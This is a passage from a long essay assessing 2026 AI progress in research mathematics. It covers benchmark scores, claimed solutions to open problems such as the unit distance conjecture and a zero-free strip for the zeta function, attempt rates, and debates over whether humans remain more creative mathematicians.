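The other three systems did much worse in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a harness called MerLean scored four, Anthropic's Siege scored three and left five questions blank, and Humanize, which runs on a model anyone can download, scored zero. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), but solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, so a harness can evidently worsen a model's performance as well as improve it.

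*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems a round, luck also matters. But by First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, and the problems probably did not get easier, since the organisers allowed longer proofs each time.

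FrontierMath, a larger test from the research group Epoch AI, uses questions with definite answers instead of proofs. When its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between good models. Skuse writes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that in spring 2026 the best score on FrontierMath as a whole was still 50%, and the team expected the test to last another year or two.

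### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath's questions have known answers, whereas solving an open problem adds to mathematics. The first large claim that a machine had solved open problems was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than a thousand open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that were already in print. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". SiliconANGLE (2026) recalled the episode the following August, when OpenAI announced ten new results. Bloom called these "big news" and ranked them above the company's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May.

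OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the August problems as having been open for at least a decade without progress on the main result. One result established that non-sofic groups exist. Roughly, these are infinite groups that finite groups cannot approximate. Another gave new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean.

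OpenAI wrote that the "total" needed to find solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 for each of the ten. Willison (2026), a blog post from the day of the news, instead put the price at just under $2,000 per problem. OpenAI's figure covers only the search for the ten solutions, not the writing, the formal proofs or any problems the model failed to solve. As Willison pointed out, the company did not disclose how many problems the model failed to solve.

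The Navier–Stokes solution, announced on 8 September, took far more computing. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly in three dimensions must continue to do so, or whether its velocity can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that the velocity can become infinite. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that the project involved about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

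How much of the credit belongs to people is disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing solutions of this kind by hand for the simpler equations of a fluid without friction. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI, took the same programme considerably further. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster published a statement describing their year of work on the problem. Gamburd says that OpenAI's system assembled its strategy "from a human program".

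If that is right, the result is strong evidence that machines can finish a proof but weaker evidence that they can start one. The machine completed an approach that people had started, and nobody knows how long it would have needed without their papers. But people also build on one another's papers, and the researchers who worked with pencil and paper had not got as far as the Navier–Stokes equations.

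### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers at once, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The papers were sorted into 372 groups, each covering one open problem. This time OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which makes it possible to calculate an attempt rate, the share of problems given to a system that it solved. The other figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and are as they stood four days after the release.

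| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 (9.3% of those given) |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases only | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete formal proof in Lean | 42% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 (21% of the 372) |
| Average computing time for a result | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
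| Proofs repaired | 14 |

About 234 of the 372 results (63%) were full solutions, so the model fully solved just under 6% of the 4,000 problems it received. Fewer than one in twenty results were withdrawn or repaired, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. They also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates are comparable only if the two lists of problems were equally hard, and the list of 4,000 probably includes many problems that a shorter list would have left out.

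The computing was cheap by September's standards. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from one prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 a result. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result including failures was almost eleven times as much, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 is well below a mathematician's annual salary. At least one of the most important results, which excludes zeros of the zeta function from part of the region where they might lie, did not come from the standard procedure and probably needed much more than three hours.

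As recently as August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed, in a passage that Gamburd quotes, that AI's successes so far were mostly counterexamples, which it found by drawing on wide knowledge and exploring paths that people would think unpromising. Such a search can refute a general claim but rarely proves one, so the share of counterexamples matters. In October, only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples.

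Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, found a similar shift from counterexamples towards proofs on a smaller scale. They took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI's models in three passes, with each later pass covering only the conjectures still unresolved. The first two passes, with versions of GPT-5.6, produced 64 counterexamples and 44 proofs. The last, with a version of GPT-6 Astra, produced six counterexamples and eleven proofs. Part of the shift may be because the earlier passes had already found the easy counterexamples, but the stronger model could evidently prove conjectures that the weaker ones could not.

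### One question or four thousand

Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, offers a useful way to think about attempt rates. For every statement there is some probability that a given machine proves it within a given computing budget. The statements whose probability is above a chosen threshold make up what Runge calls the machine's horizon. If a list has N problems, and the machine solves them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the attempt rate to expect is their average:

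(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

An average success rate of 9.3% does not show how many more problems repeated runs would solve. If each of 4,000 problems had a 9.3% chance of being solved, a second run would solve about 337 of the 3,628 left over, and further runs could eventually solve the rest. If the model was certain to solve 372 problems and unable to solve the others, a second run would add nothing. OpenAI has not published repeated runs, and outsiders cannot do them because the model is not public.

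A smaller test suggests that trying again helps little on problems a model has failed. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) consists of 398 research-level statements from theoretical computer science for models to prove. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, proved 75 of them in one run, or about 19%. If it had had the same 19% chance of proving each statement in every run, it would have proved about 136 in two runs. Repeated runs brought the total to only 94, which suggests that most statements were either within that model's reach or well outside it.

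Solving some problems on a long list is different from what a mathematician usually attempts. A company that publishes its successes can count a solution to any of 4,000 problems, but a mathematician who needs a particular theorem cares about the chance of proving that one, and the overall success rate is a poor guide to it. People who work on one question for years also change it as they go. They add assumptions, settle special cases, and sometimes find that another question was better. A machine with three hours for each problem on a fixed list has little opportunity to do this, though someone could give it years.

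Mathematicians do not publish their failures either. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a question to First Proof's June round, settled a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years, after working on it on and off for about four. Nobody recorded how many others had tried and given up, but if those attempts were counted, the human success rate on that conjecture would probably look poor too.

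First Proof's contributors were sure of full marks, but people are certain to score zero on a list of open problems, because it contains only problems they have not solved. A machine that solves 9.3% of such a list has done better on those problems than the mathematicians who tried them. This result doesn't show whether the machine could also prove the many theorems that people have proved.

Terence Tao complained in July that "successes are announced and failures are not". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him and list other gaps in the evidence from announcements: the cost is often secret, outsiders don't know how much people guided the search, some of the solution may already have been in the literature, and companies don't try different models on the same problems. Their own test fills most of these gaps. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still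 open in August, choosing those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a formal proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom think the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability, because Astra might have found arguments that it could not write out in Lean within the budget. Lean's library lacks many standard results, which makes such arguments harder to write out. They also mention that an AI agent run by Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier resolved nine of 353 formal statements from the Erdős collection.

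| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conjectures from recent papers (Jenne and colleagues) | 200 | About 105, judged by AI | About 52% |
| OpenAI's October list | About 4,000 | 372, some only in part | 9.3% |
| Erdős statements available in Lean (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Erdős conjectures that Bloom selected (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | 2 | 3% |

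The models and budgets differ from row to row, so the table cannot be used to rank the machines, but it does show how much the choice of problems matters. The high rate for recent conjectures should be read with particular caution. Jenne and colleagues had no experts check the answers, and the models classed about 60% of their own accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as ones a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. Some only exploited careless wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was presumably never meant to cover. Still, the median cost in the first pass was about a dollar, so anyone can now run such a check before publishing a conjecture, and it will sometimes keep them from publishing a false one.

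The machines' failure on Bloom's 68 conjectures shows that a large part of well-known mathematics is still out of reach for public models at that price. It does not show that humans are ahead, because people have not solved these conjectures either, in most cases after decades of attention.

### The argument from steady improvement

Some people accept that machines still have gaps but expect those gaps to close, since so many others have. Claims about what machines could not do have quickly become outdated this year.

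| Date | Claim | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The main results of the works behind most of the first ten questions are beyond current systems (*First Proof*) | In August an OpenAI model produced ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade |
| February 2026 | "Humans still rule", with public models solving two of ten questions (Harvard Gazette) | In October a public model solved seven of ten new questions on its own |
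| June 2026 | AI falls short of top human expertise, with a best score of six out of ten (Castelvecchi) | In October the best system scored nine, and no question defeated every system |

These claims were mostly true when they were made, but they described the systems of the time and were not forecasts. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist and one of the organisers, did make something like a forecast. He told the Harvard Gazette in February that it was "hard to believe" that models of the present type would suddenly produce genuinely new insights. Ten months later the results have come, but whether they contain such insights is a question about creativity, which can't be settled by counting solved problems.

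Machines' scores on mathematics problems have risen quickly since 2021. According to Skuse, the best models scored about 5% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, when it appeared that year, and over 90% by 2024. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, after people had translated the questions into formal language. A year later systems from two companies each solved five within the contest's time limits, working from the questions in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six of the 2026 problems, according to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which was meant for much harder mathematics, went from about 5% to saturation in fourteen months.

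This pattern comes partly from how people design tests. They pick problems that current models fail but better ones might solve, and retire a test once scores are high, so machines will always have done well on the old tests. That does not explain how quickly machines have improved, or their results on open problems, which nobody designed to suit a machine.

A company that tries thousands of problems and publicises the successes would seem to improve just by trying more problems, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from announcements. This selection effect is a much weaker objection to First Proof, whose organisers reported every answer from the June and October rounds and still saw scores rise. Selection therefore does not undermine the claim that machines are improving, but it is a good reason to distrust estimates of how often they solve hard problems if those estimates leave out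 the failures.

Progress might also stop. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), who works on the mathematics of black holes, rejects Jacob Tsimerman's forecast of superhuman AI mathematicians. Klainerman points out that a machine may settle a famous conjecture with a new concept, a powerful extension of known methods or sheer computation, and that these give different grounds for predicting future progress. Successes that rely on sheer computation could end when the problems it can solve run out.

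Machines' progress in mathematics could plateau, and tests on which they already score near 100% could not reveal it. There was no sign of a plateau by November, when Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A plateau would preserve only the advantages people still had when it began. It would not restore the lead they have already lost in solving clearly stated problems quickly, at low cost and across many fields.

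The objection that machines depend on human writing is harder to assess, because it has stronger and weaker versions. The simplest is that models repeat solutions they have read. Some did so in 2025, but they could not have done so on First Proof, whose questions were unpublished. On *TCSAlgBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 17.6% of the statements that appeared before the assumed end of its training data and 21.3% of those that appeared later. If it had mainly been remembering proofs, it should have done worse on the later ones.

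A more serious version holds that machines recombine methods that people invented. Three of the four systems in First Proof's June round solved Schwartz's question by adapting Schwartz's own published proof of a related theorem. Klainerman adds that a published text records an idea only after somebody has put it into words, and leaves out the thinking that produced it. Gamburd describes a test for this, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a machine with no outside data or theory is given a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan, as Ramanujan stated it, and asked whether it is true. Sarnak expects the machine to fail on this conjecture and on most theorems whose proofs draw on elaborate theories.

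No individual mathematician could pass Sarnak's test either. People proved Ramanujan's conjecture with theories that generations of others had built. Machines have not matched the collective human achievement of building those theories from almost nothing, but nobody has given them generations to try. They have begun to build on their own work. One of the October papers proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

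Machines do depend on human theories, but this doesn't yet give people a lasting advantage. It would if machines used up what existing theories allow and then stalled until people supplied something new. Runge believes that AI is already better than the best mathematicians at proving theorems, but suspects that some human work will remain beyond what machines can work out from existing knowledge. If so, attempt rates should fall as the accessible problems run out, then rise again after people introduce a new theory. Nobody has tracked these rates for long enough to tell.

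The objection that has held up best is that a model's success at proving theorems may be weak evidence of its ability at tasks that can't be checked automatically. Developers improve a model by rewarding it for success, and Lean can check proofs automatically, as often as they like, at almost no cost. Gamburd thinks this is one reason AI companies took up mathematics, and notes that nothing in such training favours readable proofs over unreadable ones.

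In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly, but referees gave a third of its answers negative scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately. Exposition and citation may both improve with time, and First Proof found the citations substantially better than before. But forecasting these abilities requires a record of scores separate from the one for correctness. No such record exists for inventing conjectures, definitions and frameworks. Abouzaid and colleagues consider that work at least as important as proving, and wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing it.

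## Are humans more creative mathematicians?

The claim that people are more creative mathematicians than machines has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that machines only recombine what people have written, while people originate ideas. The weak form is that machines can have good ideas about a stated problem but do not build theories.

In 2013 Ruelle saw two significant arguments for thinking that human mathematical creativity is unique. One is introspection. We feel ourselves thinking about a problem, and we assume that a computer, being just a machine, does not. Ruelle thought this feeling was of limited interest unless it led to a test that people pass and machines fail, and he saw no prospect of one. Introspection is also a poor guide to where ideas come from. Henri Poincaré, whom Abouzaid and colleagues cite, described mathematical creation as a largely unconscious process.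 If he was right, mathematicians cannot tell by introspection whether their ideas are recombinations of older ones.

The other argument was that there were no serious examples of creative computers. Ruelle could name only minor ones, such as programs that found new identities for certain infinite series. There are more examples now. The unit distance problem is a good one to study because nine mathematicians commented on the machine's solution in a paper that OpenAI requested.

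### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, two grid points are √m apart if their horizontal gap a and vertical gap b satisfy a² + b² = m. So he wanted a number m that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways.

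| m | Prime factors | Partners at distance √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |

Each new prime of the right kind (one more than a multiple of 4) doubles the number of partners. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger. With the best balance between the two, n points have about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly.

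Erdős also proved that the number of pairs is at most a fixed multiple of n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this exponent to 4/3, which is still the best known. Erdős conjectured that his grid was essentially the best arrangement, so that the true exponent tends to 1, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Noga Alon, one of the nine, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

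OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a positive constant. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* gives the mathematicians' simplified version of the construction.

It starts from Erdős's grid. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). All the primes that Erdős used split in two like this. Choosing one of the two factors for each prime gives the different directions in which a point has partners. Larger number systems, called number fields, contain the roots of more complicated equations. The degree of a field measures its size, and in a field of high degree a single prime can split into many factors.

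Erdős kept the field fixed and brought in more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and let the field grow. In the simplified version a single prime, 101, is enough:

1. Choose a field in which 101 splits into as many factors as the degree allows. Combining the factors in different ways gives many numbers of absolute value 1, each of which is a step of length 1 in the plane.
2. The whole numbers of the field form a regular lattice in a space with as many dimensions as the degree. Divide them all by one suitable number, take those inside a bounded region, and project them onto a plane so that no two land on the same spot.
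3. Any two of these points that differ by one of the steps are exactly 1 apart.
4. Repeat this with larger and larger fields. The number of points and the average number of partners per point both grow exponentially with the degree, so the second is at least a fixed power of the first. If a field of degree d gave 81^d points with 3^d partners each, for example, the number of partners would always be n^(1/4).

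The last step would fail if the lattice became sparse too quickly as the degree rose. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown decades earlier how to build infinite towers of fields that avoid this problem.

The improvement is tiny. In the simplified version the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the extra factor reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Erdős's grid is far better for smaller sets, but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

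### Would people have found it?

Bloom thinks people missed the construction because few of them met all four conditions for finding it, though none of the conditions is extraordinary. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (the branch of number theory that supplies the towers) to see that existing results would complete the argument.

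Will Sawin explains why it was especially hard to believe that other number fields would help. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another field and keep it fixed. Every fixed field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The bound improves only when one uses fields of ever-larger degree.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the paper's contributors "would have found a counterexample" if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they spent on the machine's solution. Tsimerman, a number theorist, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields and made no progress, which counts somewhat against this. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree increase, but it seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. This was one person's short attempt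 rather than the group effort Wood has in mind, but it shows that the right background and the right goal were not enough.

Wood adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. On this view, the machine's advantage was that it gave the problem attention that experts had not. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems. But attention can't be the whole explanation, since many people had worked on this problem. Mathematicians usually count choosing an unpopular direction and persisting with it as part of creativity.

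Arul Shankar looked at the model's written reasoning, most of which went into trying to build a counterexample. The reasoning moved quickly through ideas from many areas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Shankar concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Other contributors stressed how much was already in print. A paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh produces the steps of length 1 in a similar way, and other mathematicians had already used towers of fields to pack spheres and design codes. Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author had not known of that work, but they cannot assume this of a model trained on almost everything in print.

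The solution recombined known ideas, and experts still found it original. Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, he would have recommended it without hesitation. Human mathematics is also full of recombination. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* points out that every new definition is at some level built from existing ones. Litt compares the solution to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments. The strong form of the creativity argument treats recombination and originality as opposites, so defending it would require a standard of originality that those proofs meet and the machine's does not.

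### How many hints would an expert need?

When Gowers first heard about the result, he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent the evening getting used to the idea that it might be "all over for mathematicians very soon". The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several other experts agreed that a proof would have been worth more, because such proofs usually require insights that mathematicians can use on other problems.

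To say what would make one proof harder to find than another, Gowers uses an idea from his research group at Cambridge, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It is the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof. He measures the length in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. Length alone is not quite the right measure, because an expert could do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests a cost of something like

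2^k + t,

where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof once the hints are known.

Suppose each try takes an hour and the reconstruction takes 1,000 hours. If k is 5, there are 32 possibilities and the total is 1,032 hours, nearly all of it spent on reconstruction. If k is 20, there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and trying them all takes about 120 years. A machine a thousand times as fast would take about six weeks, but if k were 30, it would also need about 120 years. So a thousandfold increase in speed adds only about ten bits to what a blind search can reach. The length of the written proof matters much less, since pages of routine calculation add to t and not to k.

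For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. The hint takes one bit to state, because the alternative is to look for a proof, but it gives more than one bit of information to someone who does not expect it. For example, an expert who gives the conjecture a 1 in 32 chance of being false gains five bits on learning that it is false. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

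Gowers's second hint is another standard technique, which he thinks would be enough to lead a mathematician from Erdős's grid to larger number fields. He asked Sawin for the third, and Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while limiting the size of the primes. Sawin thought this would help a great deal but probably wouldn't make the rest an exercise. Gowers's impression is that the series of hints would still be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature and a hint could just tell the mathematician to look them up.

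He contrasts this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related question from Erdős, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. Guth and Katz showed that there are at least about n/log n. They brought unexpected tools into the subject, which mathematicians then used to solve many other problems. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed a much longer series of hints to find that proof. If so, machines may be ahead on problems that need wide knowledge and patience but few surprising ideas, while people may still be able to find proofs that need more hints.

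Gowers calls this wild speculation, and the measure has several weaknesses. The number of hints depends on the expert's knowledge and motivation, and on what counts as an exercise. More hints leave less to reconstruct, so k and t cannot be fixed separately. The formula also ignores the time spent exploring partial series of hints and undervalues hints that are short but very surprising, though Gowers thinks it could be adjusted for both. Hindsight is another difficulty, because people can write the hints only after they have seen a proof, when its ideas look more natural.

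He also doubted that the human advantage would last even two years. It would last only if machines were, for some fundamental reason, much less efficient than people at choosing which hints to try. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's written reasoning, though he acknowledged that each step might involve a lot of hidden work. He expected machines to solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

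### The first zero-free strip

There was less reason for relief by October, when only about a fifth of the results OpenAI released were counterexamples. The standout result was a proof about the Riemann zeta function, an infinite sum whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that they are all on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver along the edge that keeps getting narrower. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant*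 (2026) notes that the theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Nobody disputed that the theorem, if correct, was important, but opinions of its originality varied widely. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who found "nothing much" original in it. They note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis).

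In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* explains that some of those ideas were tools Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem, and that Dunn had not expected to see them in this proof.

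These judgements differ partly because they are about different things. There is little new in the ingredients, but Calegari's remark is about the result, which nobody had thought possible on its own. This difference matters for the weak form of the creativity argument. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had long expected a result like this to need new concepts, but it did not. Gowers had also thought that the unit distance problem needed a major new idea, although he was assuming that the conjecture was true. People often value theory-building because they believe the hardest problems cannot be solved without it. In these two cases, at least, they overestimated how much new theory was needed.

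Others soon began to build on the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original formulas and uses the 7/8 theorem itself to rule out zeros in more of the strip. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gives a new proof based on the number system behind Erdős's grid. Its author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a first proof, and the author then improved it. People are thus using machine-made mathematics, but mostly on the problem the machine had already worked on. It would be stronger evidence of creativity if other mathematicians used the method on unrelated questions, as they did with the tools of Guth and Katz.

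There may be less reason to think humans are more creative mathematicians now that the full Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Calegari, writing as Persiflage, published *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) three days after the proof was announced and looked forward to learning more about it "as we collectively come to understand it", so it was too early to judge how original its ideas are. Calegari also could not tell how much of Levent Alpöge's success with AI came from skill in guiding it and how much from access to better models and more computing power. If the guidance mattered, some of the originality came from a human.

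### Building theories

Theory-building changes the terms in which mathematicians state their questions, whereas even a very original proof answers a question that somebody has already stated. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes fitting new results into an existing framework from modifying the framework itself, and gives scheme theory as an example of fundamental change. Classical algebraic geometers studied the curves and surfaces that polynomial equations describe. Around 1960 Alexander Grothendieck replaced these with far more general objects, called schemes. Even the system of whole numbers has a scheme, so mathematicians could apply geometric reasoning to arithmetic.

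A good framework can make the theorems that follow look easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the theorem he ranks second among his own results as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A test that supplied the preliminaries and asked for the proof would leave out most of the creative work.

Litt also distinguishes problems from programs, which are long-term efforts to develop a whole area. In May, in his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, he wrote that many people in his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on programs. He thought that well-known open problems usually need new theory and seldom yield to a clever argument alone. AI had so far had minimal impact on his field, though he suspected that this would soon change. In September, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) still listed theory-building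 among the things that models struggle with.

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* had reached the same conclusion in August. It classed AI's results as counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, but predicted new theories before long. In a footnote to his reflections in May, Gowers also guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. None of these writers gives a reason why machines should stay behind, so their statements are good evidence that humans led in theory-building in mid-2026, but not that the lead will last.

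The October results impressed many mathematicians but did not settle the question. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer says the trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions "deeply creative". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes something similar in an AI proof about quantum games. According to Yuen, the proof starts where Yuen's own 2016 paper left off and gets past that paper's limits with techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew.

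Both cases recombine existing ideas well enough to impress the people who had those ideas, but neither is a new theory. Sauer still warned mathematicians against falling back on whatever qualities they currently regard as human, because their role would keep shrinking. In the same collection, Nicholas Williams responded to the general excitement by pointing out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good.

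A machine-made theory might be hard to recognise at first. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* argues that people can tell whether a concept is really new only in retrospect, and predicts that the really new ones will be short and widely reused. One of its examples is group theory, which grew out of a question about solving equations. Évariste Galois died in 1832, Joseph Liouville published Galois's main papers in 1846, and Camille Jordan's book on groups did not appear until 1870. Mathematicians can read and respond faster now, but the October papers are only two months old. The follow-ups to the zero-free strip show that others will reuse a machine's theorems and methods, but it is too soon to conclude anything from how few of its definitions they have taken up.

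Researchers could avoid the wait by leaving a known concept out of a model's training data and checking whether the model reinvents it. *Nothing from Something* (2026) did this with zero. The researchers trained small models, with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that require it. The models had difficulty with these, though training on ordinary language helped. Current models are vastly larger, so their abilities could be quite different. Zero also appears many times in their training data, so researchers would have to train a new model from scratch to repeat the test.

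The purpose of theories might give humans a lasting edge. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh argues that mathematicians choose concepts partly because they suit human psychology. Given a question about whole numbers, Venkatesh reflexively looks at remainders after division by a prime, because most school algebra still works with them. On one contest problem about two numbers a and b, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof immediately used remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. Ordinary division can fail with these remainders, which Venkatesh finds mentally stressful. A number theorist can translate between the two approaches, but there is no particular reason for AlphaProof to favour primes, because its limits on time and memory are so different from a person's.

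Venkatesh also describes how he and his collaborators worked out much of a theory of objects called hyperspherical varieties before they had the five axioms that now define them. They relied on a supply of examples, ways of making new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have. A model could in principle use a concept in the same way without ever writing down a definition, and searching its papers for new terms would not reveal the concept.

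Machines may also need theories less than people do. Ruelle observed that definitions help people break mathematics into units of a few lines, whereas a computer could handle 100,000 pages at once. If machines can keep track of details that people need a theory to leave out, the fact that machines have built few theories is weak evidence that they cannot build them.

People could still be better at making theories for one another, because they can try out a definition on themselves and see whether it makes a subject clearer. But a model trained on centuries of mathematics can learn which concepts people kept and which they abandoned, and it could test new ones on human readers. Whether that would be enough to match people is unknown. Ruelle feared another outcome, in which machines answer our questions efficiently but think with no structure people can recognise. He compared watching such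 a machine do mathematics to a chimpanzee watching a scientist read a book on Galois theory.

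## Are humans better at judging what is true and what is worth doing?

A mathematician who has an idea must judge whether it is true and whether it is worth years of work. People who say that humans are more rational than machines in mathematics usually mean that humans make these judgments better. Good judges need at least three abilities: they hold beliefs that match the evidence, notice their own errors, ideally before sharing a proof, and direct their limited effort to problems they can solve and that matter. Researchers can measure all three in people and machines, though the third is by far the hardest.

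### How often are mathematicians wrong?

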